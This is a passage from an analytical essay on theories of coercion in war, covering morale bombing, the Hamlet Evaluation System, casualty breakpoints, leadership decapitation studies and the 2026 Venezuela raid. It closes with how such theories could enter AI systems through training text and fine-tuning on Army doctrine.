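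Morale fell further in Japan. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), about 2% of Japanese people thought defeat probable in June 1944. The share reached 19% in March 1945, when the night fire raids on cities began, then rose to 46% in June and 68% just before the surrender. Over half of those who expected defeat gave air attacks other than the atomic bombs as the main reason. Some 64% of the population said they had reached a point where they personally could not go on.

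They went on anyway, because police control and habits of obedience held until the end. The investigators thought most people would have passively faced death if the Emperor had ordered it. A small group of leaders decided to surrender, and most of the public learned of it from a radio broadcast. Fear of unrest may still have influenced those leaders. In February 1945 the former prime minister Fumimaro Konoe warned the Emperor that a communist revolution might accompany defeat. Byman and Waxman suspected that a similar fear influenced Milosevic in 1999.

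### The dehousing memorandum

In August 1941 an analysis of photographs found that only about one in three British bomber crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. In early 1942 the bomber force needed a target it could hit, and on February 14 the Air Ministry ordered it to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Six weeks later the physicist Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's closest scientific adviser, sent the prime minister a short calculation of what such bombing could do, which became known as the "dehousing" memorandum.

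The calculation had four steps.

1. A new bomber would fly about 14 missions and carry about 3 tons on each, so it would drop roughly 40 tons in its lifetime.
2. German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns suggested that one ton of bombs on a built-up area destroyed 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless. One bomber would therefore make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
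3. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their total load fell on built-up areas, it would make between 20 million and 40 million people homeless.
4. Germany's 58 largest towns had about 22 million inhabitants, so most of them would lose their homes.

On morale, Lindemann wrote that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than having friends or even relatives killed, and that Hull had shown signs of strain after losing only a tenth of its houses. He thought the bombers could do ten times as much harm to each German town, and had little doubt that this would "break the spirit of the people".

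The scientific critics who saw the memorandum attacked its numbers. Henry Tizard, another government adviser, thought the estimate of destroyed houses was about five times too high, and the physicist Patrick Blackett thought it was about six times too high. Later evidence supported them. American investigators estimated that bombing had destroyed about 1.9 million German homes by the end of the war in 1945, which would have housed about 9.5 million people at Lindemann's own ratio of five to a dwelling.

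Lindemann's claim about morale was weaker still. He took his damage figures for Hull and Birmingham from a survey that reached nearly the opposite conclusion about morale. The zoologist Solly Zuckerman and the physicist J. D. Bernal, who conducted it for the Ministry of Home Security, found no evidence of panic in either town and no measurable effect on health. Many people in Hull had left the city each night to sleep in the countryside. Newspapers treated this as a sign of breaking morale, but Zuckerman and Bernal called it a considered response to the situation. Their final report is dated April 8, nine days after Lindemann's memorandum, so he may have worked from preliminary results.

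The German interviews of 1945 allow a direct check on both of his claims about morale. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey combined dozens of answers into an index and found high morale among 59% of people in undamaged towns, 44% in towns that had lost between 1% and 19% of their buildings, and 40% in towns that had lost 60% to 80%. Most of the drop had already appeared in the lightly damaged towns, so one cannot assume that ten times the destruction in Hull would have ten times the effect on morale. Losing a relative also mattered more than losing property. Morale was high among 53% of people who had suffered only property damage, against 35% of those who had suffered an injury or a casualty in the immediate family.

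Lindemann multiplied overoptimistic inputs to estimate how many people bombing would make homeless, then took that number as a prediction of broken spirit. Only this last step relied on a theory of victory, and Tizard and Blackett could have corrected every input without changing it. The order to attack morale was already six weeks old, so the calculation made an existing government policy appear to rest on a quantitative forecast.

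### Scoring villages in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had a similar theory on a smaller scale. General William Westmoreland, the US commander, expected bombs and shells to destroy the morale of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, as well as their forces. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued that reprisals would make guerrilla war more damaging for those who waged it. Aircraft dropped leaflets with a picture of a flattened village and a warning that villages supporting the Viet Cong would look the same. Because many guerrillas were part-time fighters who lived among their neighbors, the same bombs were supposed to frighten civilians and break fighting units.

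The Hamlet Evaluation System helped determine where the bombs fell. From 1967, American district advisers used their judgment to grade each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions on the ground, so the US government hired a consulting firm to replace them with an algorithm. Economists Dell and Querubin (2017) reconstructed the algorithm in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*.

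Advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about security, politics and economic life in each hamlet. The designers sorted most of these into 19 groups, or submodels, and the computer scored each group separately. The computer first treated the hamlet as equally likely to belong to any of the five classes. It then revised those probabilities after each answer using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence.

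Suppose, with invented numbers, that insurgents collected no taxes in a hamlet, and that this is 90% likely in an A hamlet, 70% in a B, 50% in a C, 30% in a D and 10% in an E. Multiplying each figure by the grade's starting probability of 20%, then rescaling so that the total is 100%, gives a 36% chance that the hamlet is an A, 28% a B, 20% a C, 12% a D and 4% an E. An A is worth 5 points, a B 4, and so on down to 1 for an E, so the expected score is 3.8. The computer rounded this to 4, a B, then combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time into a single grade, which was all that planners received.

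The probabilities used in the formula were less scientific than the formula. For one submodel, the designers asked military field officers to estimate them. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers discarded the extreme answers and averaged the rest.

This rounding makes the system useful to researchers today. A submodel score of 4.49 became a B and a score of 4.51 became an A, although the two hamlets might be nearly identical. No one could aim for one side of a threshold, because the unrounded scores never left the computer's memory. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables in uncataloged papers at Fort McNair in Washington. They took the answers from data tapes that survived because someone subpoenaed them in a lawsuit against IBM. They then recalculated the exact scores and compared hamlets just below a threshold with hamlets just above it.

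In the quarter after scoring, the share of months with strikes near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it, against an average of 28%. Before the scoring, the two groups had similar levels of bombing and insurgent activity. The gap did not appear for scores from 1969, when the computer calculated them but the military did not distribute them. The score does not seem to have affected ground operations, naval attacks or aid teams, so the extra bombing is the likely cause of later differences between the two groups.

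Dell and Querubin found that bombing backfired. Compared with no bombing, an average amount raised the probability that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, against a sample average of 38%, and the probability that it had an active Viet Cong political organization by 25 points. The probability that the local government collected taxes fell by 25 points, and access to primary school fell by 16 points. Bombing also did not drive many people into the cities, which some strategists had hoped it would do.

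The researchers extrapolated these large figures from a much smaller difference in bombing, assuming that each additional strike has the same effect. Falling below a threshold changed long-run bombing by only 4.4 points, whereas the headline comparison runs from zero to the average of 26 points, about six times as far. Their results also apply only to places that planners bombed because of a grade. Planners with good intelligence about a valuable target would have attacked it whatever the score.

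Other research is mixed. Dell and Querubin cite a 2009 study of Chechnya by Jason Lyall, which found that villages shelled by Russian forces had fewer insurgent attacks afterward. Still, Dell and Querubin's own results count against Westmoreland's expectation, and their test of it is unusually convincing because it compares near-identical hamlets.

In this system, the assumption about bombing came from how planners used the output. The grade estimated how secure a hamlet was, not what would make it more secure. It worked tolerably well as an estimate, since large changes in the score tracked real changes in security. Planners treated a bad grade as one reason to bomb, along with factors such as enemy movements and the position of friendly troops.

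The arrangement also hid the theory's failures. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made more bombing likely. Planners saw that the hamlet was insecure but had no sign that they had helped to make it so. The computers in Saigon and Washington held records that could have exposed the problem, but nobody compared bombed hamlets with similar ones that had not been bombed.

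### Casualty breakpoints

Because real units rarely fight to the last soldier, many designers of battle simulations have used a breakpoint, a percentage of casualties at which a unit gives up. Some set one number for every unit. Others draw it at random from a "break curve", which gives the probability that a force will have quit by the time it has lost a given percentage of its people. When the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the US military, tested the idea in 1971, fixed breakpoints were used in its own FAST-VAL model of air strikes supporting ground troops and in simulations at the Research Analysis Corporation and the Center for Naval Analyses.

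Such a rule can determine how valuable a weapon appears. Suppose a simulated company breaks at 30% casualties. A bomb that raises its losses to 29% seems useless, while one that raises them to 31% breaks the company and wins the battle for the attacker. An analyst could buy the second bomb because of a threshold that nobody has checked.

Woodford (2018), in *Breakpoints in U.S. Army Doctrine*, notes that an Army manual used similar numbers, counting an enemy unit as suppressed after 3% losses, neutralized after 10% and destroyed after 30%. The figures had been in use for decades, and Woodford could not find their source. Woodford knew of only two studies of breakpoints since 1954, and both suggested that casualties alone seldom explain why a unit breaks. Collapse is also hard to study because it is rare. In an early study that the Dupuy Institute (2018) describes, researchers found only five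 cases of a collapsing defense, four from the same engagement, and discarded the category as unrepresentative.

The most thorough test came from Helmbold (1971), in *Decision in Battle*, the RAND report. Helmbold stated the usual rule as three assumptions. Each side has its own breakpoint, independent of the other's, and loses the battle when its casualties reach that point. The same break curves apply to all battles. Finally, the two sides' losses rise together according to one fixed relationship, so that anyone who knows the defender's share of casualties can calculate the attacker's:

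f_attacker = ψ(f_defender)

Here f is the fraction of a force lost as casualties, and ψ is any increasing function. Helmbold realized that battles won by attackers and battles won by defenders give separate estimates of this relationship, and that the estimates must agree. For example, if attackers always lose twice the fraction that defenders do, they must do so whether they win or lose.

Helmbold tested the breakpoint hypothesis on 1,080 battles from Gaston Bodart's historical reference work *Kriegs-Lexikon*. The loser's casualties, as a proportion of its force, were about twice the winner's, whichever side attacked. Battles that the attacker lost therefore imply ψ(u) ≈ 2u, while battles that the defender lost imply ψ(u) ≈ u/2, so no single function fits both. The result held when Helmbold separated the 933 open battles, where either side could withdraw, from the 147 sieges and similar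 actions, where one side was trapped. Helmbold judged the hypothesis "untenable".

One fix was to use a different relationship depending on which side won. This matched the casualty figures better, but a simulation can't use it to predict the winner, because the winner has to be specified first. The losses were also far less regular than any such rule requires. In the open battles the winner lost 7.7% on average and the loser 15.8%, but the winner's loss rate explained only about 7% of the variation in the loser's.

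Helmbold's word "untenable" applies to a package of assumptions taken together, and the fault may lie in the assumed fixed relationship between the two sides' losses. Some units may still quit at a certain level of casualties. Historical totals can also include soldiers whom the winner killed after the loser had broken. Helmbold could not remove these deaths, which would inflate the loser's share. Rotte and Bauer later used data from Helmbold and the political scientist Allan Stam, and found that a side's decision to stop depended more on how far its own position had worsened since the start than on how it compared with the opponent. That gives some support to the intuition behind breakpoints.

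However, the rule that designers used in simulations to turn bomb damage into victories had failed when checked against the historical record. The morale assumption was built into the rule, where people using the results were unlikely to see it. A commander who reads that an air strike won a simulated battle has no reason to ask what casualty percentage the programmer chose as the point where morale collapses.

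### Models that leave will out

Removing the rule creates the opposite problem. If only death or injury can make soldiers in a simulation stop fighting, the designer has assumed their will is unlimited. *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018), another RAND study, found that US military wargames and simulations either ignored will or included only minor substitutes for it. In a War on the Rocks essay, the RAND researchers noted the irony that American military theory describes war as a contest of wills, while in practice the armed forces treat it as mechanical.

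Commercial wargame designers had done more than the military to represent morale. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Thoughts on Commercial Wargames in RAND Report Will to Fight* (2018), a hobbyist's blog post, repeats a quotation in the RAND report from the journalist Michael Peck, who complained that military games were "firepower-fetish attrition models". It also describes the RAND team's praise for *WWII Micro Squad*, a game with miniature soldiers in which leadership, morale and cohesion affect every fight. According to Hodges, Connable and colleagues, researchers had been trying to represent human behavior in military simulations since at least 1997, but the Army's modeling office formally recognized the gap in this area only in 2018.

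Leaving out morale can mislead planners in either direction. The Afghan army had more soldiers and heavier weapons than the Taliban in 2021 but collapsed within weeks. In February 2022, many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, but it held. Predictions based on troop and equipment counts would have been wrong in both cases, as would those from a model that assumed either unlimited will or a fixed breakpoint.

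In test runs, Connable and colleagues found that adding factors for will always changed the result of a simulated battle, sometimes by a lot. Leaving will out therefore affects the output, but the new results aren't necessarily more accurate, because adding almost any active variable to a simulation will change what happens. Checking their accuracy would require comparing the runs with real battles, as Helmbold did with breakpoints. Until then, a designer who adds will to a model may be replacing one unexamined assumption with another. The comparison is difficult partly because a unit's casualties are easier to count than its trust in its officers.

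For whole countries, McNerney, Connable and colleagues proposed a model in *National Will to Fight* with 15 variables that analysts can adapt to different conflicts. They offered it as an exploratory way to organize judgment, and it does not calculate a breaking point. RAND defines national will to fight as a government's determination to keep up military and other operations, a definition Douhet would not have chosen. On that view, civilian misery matters only so far as it changes the minds of the people who govern.

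## Removing an enemy's leaders

If a war ends when a government changes its mind, an attacker may prefer to skip the population and go after the people who govern. Leadership removal, also called decapitation, means killing or capturing an opponent's leaders to make the opponent collapse or concede. Collapse and concession are different results, and people who propose leadership removal may have any of four aims in mind. In the case of the seized island, they would look like this:

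1. Paralyzing command. The attacker kills the president and the top generals, or cuts their communications, so that the garrison gets no useful orders while the attacker's troops land.
2. Forcing a policy change. The attacker removes the president and expects the successor to order a withdrawal.
3. Replacing a regime. The attacker wants a different kind of government in the neighbor's capital, which may then give up the island along with much else.
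4. Destroying an armed group. A militia holds the island instead of a state's army, and the attacker expects it to fall apart without its commander.

Achieving one of these aims can undermine another. To order a withdrawal, a successor has to be alive, in touch with the garrison and fairly sure that the soldiers will obey. An attack that paralyzes command makes all three less likely, and a purge of the old regime may remove the officials who could have arranged the withdrawal. The aims also differ in time scale, since paralysis is needed only until the troops are ashore, while nobody can judge a new regime for years.

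### Warden's rings and effects-based operations

Warden, the Air Force colonel who promoted decapitation, pictured the enemy as a system of five concentric rings. From the center outward, they are leadership; system essentials such as electricity and fuel; infrastructure such as roads and railways; the population; and the armed forces in the field. Each ring contains centers of gravity. In US and NATO doctrine, a center of gravity is a source of the enemy's strength or will, and a plan should aim at it.

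A planner who follows Warden first decides what the enemy's leaders should end up doing, then looks in each ring for the few things on which the rest depends. Those things can have rings of their own. A power grid, for example, has a control room, fuel supplies, transmission lines, workers and guards. The planner attacks the leaders directly if possible, and otherwise chooses targets in the other rings for their effect on the leaders. Aircraft then strike as many rings as they can at once, so that the enemy has no time to repair one thing before losing the next. Warden expected the leaders either to concede or to lose the ability to run the war.

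For the island, Warden's method targets the president's bunker first and the garrison last, because the garrison is in the outermost ring. Pape's denial strategy would start with the garrison. The rings are a good way to turn a country into a list of targets, but they do much less to explain why hitting those targets would lead anyone to give up the island. Critics say the theory restates older ideas about strategic bombing, although Warden gave leaders the priority that Douhet had given to civilian morale.

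David Deptula, the main author of the daily attack plans for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, used a related approach later called effects-based operations. The planner starts with the desired effect and works back to the action that would produce it. Deptula sent enough aircraft to stop each Iraqi air-defense center from working rather than enough to flatten it, which freed other aircraft for other targets. The planners judged success by whether the center still worked. NATO later used the same logic in Serbia, where aircraft dropped reels of conductive fiber on power lines and cut about 70% of the electricity supply in the first attack.

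An attacker can observe these physical effects within hours. The approach becomes doubtful when the last step is a leader's decision to concede, because success in the earlier steps is little evidence that the leader will do so.

In August 2008 General James Mattis, who ran the US command responsible for joint doctrine, ordered it to stop using the term "effects-based operations". He wrote that the idea was "fundamentally flawed" and gave people an inflated sense of how predictable war is. Defenders replied that the idea was sensible but one version had overloaded it with databases and software. The Air Force kept the approach. Military laboratories had tried to build software that would recommend courses of action based on their expected effects long before language models existed, and the Army's attempt had failed by the time Mattis wrote.

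### Do armed groups survive the loss of a leader?

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, senior Bush administration officials came to see killing or capturing al-Qaeda's leaders as "the silver bullet against terrorism", according to Texas National Security Review's *No Silver Bullets*. Researchers have since collected hundreds of such cases and disagree about what they show.

The best-known skeptic is the political scientist Jenna Jordan. For a 2009 article, she examined 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which a government targeted a terrorist group's leader or someone just below the leader. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, Jordan counted an incident as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years, and 17% of the incidents met that standard. Groups that had not lost a leader were more likely to collapse than groups that had,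 especially among large, old and religious organizations.

Removing leaders seems to work far less often against older groups. *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime* (Rajan, 2026) gives a success rate of 29% for groups less than ten years old and almost zero for groups over forty. The analysis was written for the John Quincy Adams Society, a network interested in a more restrained US foreign policy. Jordan's explanation is that older and larger groups develop offices, a hierarchy and rules for succession, while religious groups can often draw on support from the surrounding community. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, has both that kind of organization and community support. According to a review from NDU Press (2023) of a later book by Jordan, its leadership had survived 81 targeting incidents.

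Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, used a different method and reached a result more favorable to removing leaders. Price, then a US Army major, followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008, leaving out those that had carried out fewer than four attacks or killed nobody, unless a major power listed them as terrorists. Price used a survival model to estimate how likely a group was to end in a given year if it had lasted that long. Groups that had lost a leader were between 3.6 and 6.7 times as likely to end as those that had not, depending on how long Price assumed the effect would last.

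The effect shrank as groups aged, as in Jordan's data. Killing or capturing a leader in a group's first year made the group more than eight times as likely to end. The effect was about half as large after ten years and may have disappeared after twenty. Price contradicts Jordan on size and religion. A group's size made no difference, and religious groups were generally less likely to end than nationalist ones but almost five times as likely to end after losing a leader.

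Both studies face the problem that governments do not choose targets at random. They may hunt the leaders of the most dangerous groups, which would make removing leaders look less effective than it is, or they may catch leaders mainly when a group is already falling apart, which would make it look more effective than it is. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) addresses this by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, since failure is often a matter of luck. In 1916, American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill.

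Johnston identified 118 attempts to kill or capture the top leaders of insurgent groups in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, and 46 of the attempts succeeded. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These are large effects, since in an average year only about 9% of campaigns ended and governments won about 5%. Johnston also found that insurgent attacks and deaths fell, but only after adjusting for region and type of attempt.

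Successful attempts could also look better than failed ones because failures do harm, for example when a missile misses a leader and kills the neighbors. Johnston therefore compared both with similar years in which nobody tried to remove a leader. Failed attempts had no detectable effect, while successful ones had about the same benefit as in the comparison with failures.

### Why the answers differ

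| Study | What it counted | Comparison | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Incidents involving top leaders and those just below them | Groups that had not lost a leader | Two years of inactivity |
| Price | Terrorist groups, with losses of top leaders only | Groups that had not lost a leader, year by year | The group ends, however long that takes |
| Johnston | Attempts on top insurgent leaders | Failed attempts | The campaign ends, or the government wins, that year |

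Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure success. Suppose a typical group has a 5% chance of ending each year, and losing its leader raises this to 20%. Of 100 groups that lose a leader, 36 will end within two years. By Jordan's measure, removing the leader fails 64% of the time, but by Price's it quadruples the rate at which groups end. Price's real data fit this pattern, since only 30% of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years.

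Counting incidents also gives more weight to the toughest groups, because a group that survives is counted again each time it loses a leader. A group like Hamas can add dozens of failures this way. If five groups collapse after losing one leader each, and five others each survive the loss of ten, then half of the groups collapsed but only 5 of the 55 removals (9%) ended a group.

Jordan's finding that groups collapse less often after losing a leader is harder to reconcile with the others. It may partly reflect the fact that longer-lived groups have more time in which to lose a leader, and so are overrepresented among the groups that did. Price's model reduces this problem by counting a group as having lost its leader only from the year of the loss. Without that correction, the difference is modest. By 2008, about 70% of the groups that had lost a leader had ended, compared with 58% of the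 rest.

In *Article Review 15*, which covers the two newer studies, Jordan (2012) questions Price's long time horizon. Jordan asks how long the remaining 70% of groups took to end, since a collapse ten years after a killing probably has other causes. One of Price's checks addresses another concern, that badly run groups both lose their leaders and fail. Groups whose leaders died of illness or in accidents were about 2.5 times as likely to end as others, but the estimate is shaky because there were so few such deaths.

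Johnston has the strongest design of the three, but it assumes that luck decides which attempts succeed. Countries where attempts succeeded were similar in wealth, regime type and terrain to those where attempts failed, though somewhat more populous. None of these factors measures how well a government has infiltrated a group, and a good informer may help it both catch the leader and win the war. Raids removed the leader 64% of the time and bombs 29%, which suggests that circumstances matter as well as luck, although Johnston's estimates barely changed after adjusting for the method of attack.

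Jordan also objects that insurgents and terrorist groups are different populations, and that Johnston's data stop in 2003 and so leave out many later killings that did not destroy the group. Johnston found signs that removing leaders works better in older campaigns, the opposite of what the other two studies found. Jordan suspects this is because Johnston split the campaigns only once, at ten years, which would hide a decline in effectiveness after twenty.

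Together, the studies indicate that removing a young group's top leader probably makes the group more likely to end, but most groups survive for at least two more years after losing a leader. The studies give little reason to expect groups over twenty years old to collapse. Johnston recommends removing leaders as part of a wider campaign, not as a substitute for one.

Israel's recent killings are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In September 2024 Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the Lebanese group Hezbollah for three decades, along with much of its senior command. Two months later Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire, although it had long insisted on fighting until the war in Gaza ended. The killings may have forced this change, but denial explains it about as well, because Israeli troops had also invaded southern Lebanon and destroyed many of Hezbollah's rockets. Israel killed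 Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, in October 2024. A ceasefire began in January 2025 but broke down in March, and the war went on until another ceasefire in October 2025. Neither killing destroyed the group it targeted, as Jordan would have predicted from the groups' age and size.

### Killing or replacing the head of a state

A planner cannot apply these figures directly to a government. A state usually has a constitution that names the successor, an army that takes orders from an office rather than a person, and far more people who can do the leader's job than a guerrilla movement has. Johnston's 32 points describe guerrilla movements, so a planning tool that used them to estimate the odds of success against a president would be using the wrong base rate. Pape concluded in 1996 that attacks on leaders had never worked as a means of coercion in wars between states.

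Before Johnston, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken had made a similar comparison of successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875. Chance often decided these too. In November 1939, for example, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off beside the podium. A country whose autocrat was assassinated was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived, according to NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a summary of the study. Killing democratic leaders had no comparable effect. Assassinations tended to make small conflicts worse but may have helped to end large ones.

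This is good evidence that individual autocrats matter, but it doesn't show that killing one gets an enemy state to comply. Some of the attempts were by lone gunmen and domestic conspirators, who weren't making demands on behalf of a foreign government. A more democratic successor might still refuse to give up the island, and could be more popular for refusing. Some of the 13 points may also come from the failed attempts, if dictators who survive become more repressive.

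Alexander Downes, a political scientist, has studied what happens when foreigners remove a government and decide what follows. According to a review from H-Diplo/ISSF, he and Jonathan Monten counted a case as imposed regime change when one state used force or threats to remove the person who actually governed another. A note on Downes's book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo lists three types, in which the intervener removes only the leader, removes the leader and builds new institutions, or restores an earlier regime.

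In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) compiled the cases of regime change from the past two centuries and found that it made civil war in the target state and the violent removal of its next leader more likely. It did not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervening and target states. According to a review in Responsible Statecraft, replacing one leader with another is the most common type of regime change and the most likely to fail. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke 2016) found that imposed regime changes damaged relations between the two states more often than they improved them.

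An imposed ruler has to please both the foreign patron and people at home, who want different things. A ruler who obeys the patron risks a revolt, and one who turns on the patron may be the next it tries to remove. Good Authority's *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran* adds that dictators are most at risk, because they often have little support at home and depend most on the patron.

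Iran in 1953 is the standard example. The United States and Britain organized a coup against the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, who had nationalized the country's British-owned oil company, and restored the Shah to power. A planner judging the coup in 1960 would have called it a success, because the Shah was an American ally. He ruled for 26 years after the coup, until a revolution brought in the Islamic Republic.

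Selection bias is a problem here too, because stable countries seldom attract this kind of intervention, and a country already close to civil war may have one regardless of who is in charge. Downes tried to allow for this by matching similar countries and by comparing successful regime changes with failed ones. Some regime changes did succeed, such as those in West Germany and Japan after 1945. Rajan considers them exceptions, because both countries had features that help imposed democracy last, such as high incomes and strong bureaucracies. Both had also lost a total war and were under military occupation, which is very different from having a president killed in an air strike.

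Downes's pessimism about imposed regime change is compatible with the result for assassinated autocrats. People inside the country usually choose the successor after an assassination, but an intervener that imposes regime change has a large say in the choice, which creates problems for the new ruler.

### Venezuela in 2026

In early January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an overnight raid. They killed dozens of military and security officials and lost nobody. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and quickly began to cooperate with Washington. This appears to be the strongest recent case for removing a state's leader.

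The successor's behavior changed much more than the system of government. Rajan reports that Rodríguez had coordinated with US officials before the raid, welcomed Maduro's removal, and promised to work with American oil companies. By the spring, the authoritarian structures through which Maduro had ruled were still largely in place, under someone from the same leadership.

The operation clearly achieved one of the four aims, a change of policy, at least for the first few months. It did not replace the regime, and the US government may not have wanted it to. Rajan calls the American approach "regime management", in which a weakened government stays in place and does what Washington asks. Paralyzing command mattered only during the raid, because Venezuela's generals had no wider war to direct. The studies of insurgents and terrorists have little bearing on this case because Maduro's government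 was not an armed group.

Even the policy change does not fit theories of coercion well. In Pape's formula, force works by lowering the value of resisting, but the raid may not have lowered it much for anyone in Caracas. It removed a leader who would not concede and left in charge Rodríguez, who had already offered to concede. Fear of a second raid may also have kept her cooperative, and the public evidence does not show how much each factor mattered. The difference matters to planners because threats can work on many governments, whereas removing a leader in this way requires a willing successor who is already next in line.

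The regime change in Venezuela replaced one leader with another, the type Downes found most likely to fail. But the dangers Downes identified, civil war and the violent overthrow of the new ruler, can take years to appear, so a few quiet months in Caracas do little to contradict that research and don't confirm it.

Rajan attributes the quick result to weaknesses that other states may not share. Maduro lacked the personal following of his predecessor, Hugo Chávez, and bought the loyalty of officers with drug money, so few people had a reason to defend him once he was gone. Rajan expects a government to survive the loss of its leader if it has deep institutions, an elite that stays united, and a public that rallies against foreign attack. By that test, Venezuela was a poor guide to Iran. The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28, less than two months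 after the raid.

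## How a strategic theory could enter an AI system

Designers wrote breakpoints into the code of older battle simulations. A language model has no equivalent line of code, but a theory of victory could reach it by at least seven routes. It could come from the general text a company trains the model on, further training on military documents, manuals that staff supply with a question, or a planning template the model has to fill in. It could also come from officers who rate the model's answers during training, the goal engineers set for the system, or a user's stated beliefs, if the model's answers conform to them.

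Several of these routes start from military doctrine, so the strength of the concern depends partly on current doctrine, which is more cautious than its reputation suggests.

### What current doctrine contains

The U.S. Air Force's current guidance on the kind of bombing that Douhet and Warden promoted is *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-02, Strategic Attack* (2025). The foreword describes such attacks as "rapid and potentially decisive blows to punish an adversary". In the planning chapters, however, the Air Force treats bombing to cause unrest as risky, because the law of war forbids direct attacks on civilians, commanders can't easily measure the results, and the attacks may have "effects opposite those intended". It accepts the method only in a limited role, in support of other objectives, whereas Douhet expected unrest to end the war.

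The Air Force writes that killing leaders works best against "a single charismatic and authoritarian figure" whom the enemy cannot easily replace. This fits the research fairly well, since Rajan expected states with deep institutions to survive the loss of a leader. The Air Force also expects success against organizations with rigid hierarchies, because US forces can find the leaders and then their replacements. This fits less well with Jordan's explanation that hierarchy and rules for succession help older groups survive. The Air Force adds in the same passage that US forces have often spared national leaders, partly so that someone remains to make peace with.

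Joint doctrine, which covers all the US services, also distinguishes compellence from brute force, which it calls forcible action. An officer who understands this distinction should at least ask why a bombed government would choose to give in.

The previous edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-70, Strategic Attack*, was closer to Pape in two respects. It described denial as the main way strategic attack coerces an enemy. It also warned that strikes meant to turn a regime's supporters against it can backfire, as in Libya in 1986, when American bombing appeared to strengthen Muammar Gaddafi against his rivals. Neither statement is in the 2025 edition, which was renumbered to give it "a more prominent position", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-02, Strategic Attack*.

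At least one change, however, fits Pape's argument. The older edition illustrated an attack on the enemy's strategy with the 1943 bombing of Rome's railyards, which it credited with helping to drive Mussolini from power. The new edition instead uses the 1944 Allied attacks on French railways, which kept German reinforcements from reaching Normandy. This is a clear example of denial, although the new edition no longer uses the word.

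The U.S. Air Force publication is less careful in its historical examples than in its advice. One box states as fact that American pressure led Iran to reduce its support for the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, but gives no evidence. Another passage says the bombing of December 1972 compelled North Vietnam to settle, and leaves out the failed conventional offensive that Pape considered decisive. A reader or a model could learn the lesson of these examples and miss the warnings in the main text.

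The Air Force advises commanders to be patient when they see no progress, because the effects of strategic attack may build up out of sight until the enemy's system suddenly fails. This may be true of some campaigns, but the advice is hard to test because a lack of results never counts against the plan. A planner could use it to justify continuing almost any bombing. Elsewhere, the Air Force does warn planners against reading the evidence to suit their expectations.

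### General training text

Companies train commercial models on enormous amounts of public text, and much US doctrine is public, including superseded editions. According to a US Air Force manual written soon after the Kosovo war and still on a government website, air power in the 1991 Gulf War "achieved paralysis of the enemy at all levels of war". The 2025 doctrine lists the same war among examples that "did not achieve complete paralysis". A model may have learned from both, and nothing in ordinary training marks the later statement as a correction of the earlier one.

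One possible result is an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because people often wrote it in the text it learned from. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced the term with TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. In their 2021 experiments, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones because they had learned more from their training text, including the misconceptions.

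The closest parallel to an AI system inheriting discredited military theory comes from medicine. For years, standard formulas for kidney function gave a different result for Black patients. American kidney specialists recommended a formula without race in 2021. In 2023, Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues put nine questions about race and medicine to four chatbots, five times each, and all four repeated discredited ideas at least some of the time. On kidney function, the two OpenAI models defended the racial adjustment with false claims about Black people's muscle mass. The old formulas had been in textbooks and clinical calculators for much longer than the correction.

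The study is evidence that the mechanism exists, but those four chatbots are long out of date, so it doesn't show how often current models make the same mistakes. Companies can also train a model to avoid a particular error once someone has published it.

Companies would find it harder to correct a model's theories of coercion. Kidney specialists agreed on a replacement formula, so a company can check a model against it. No comparable body rules on whether bombing breaks morale, scholars still dispute parts of the evidence, and the latest Air Force edition dropped a statement that agreed with much of it. The error would also be harder to notice in use, because a planner can't test two theories on the same war the way a doctor can run two formulas on the same patient.

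### Further training on doctrine: the case of TRACLM

Engineers can fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a narrower set of documents. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how the Army's Research and Analysis Center did this to make TRACLM, a family of three models meant for general Army use.

The center downloaded its training text, 4,329 unclassified documents, from the Army's publishing website. The documents contained about 82 million tokens (words or parts of words). Regulations made up 20% of the text, manuals on techniques 19% and technical manuals 15%. The Army Doctrine Publications, which set out the service's main principles, made up 1%, and strategic documents less than that. Most of the text is about how the Army runs itself, its equipment and its units. Fine-tuning on military manuals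 can therefore teach a model very little about why an enemy government gives in.

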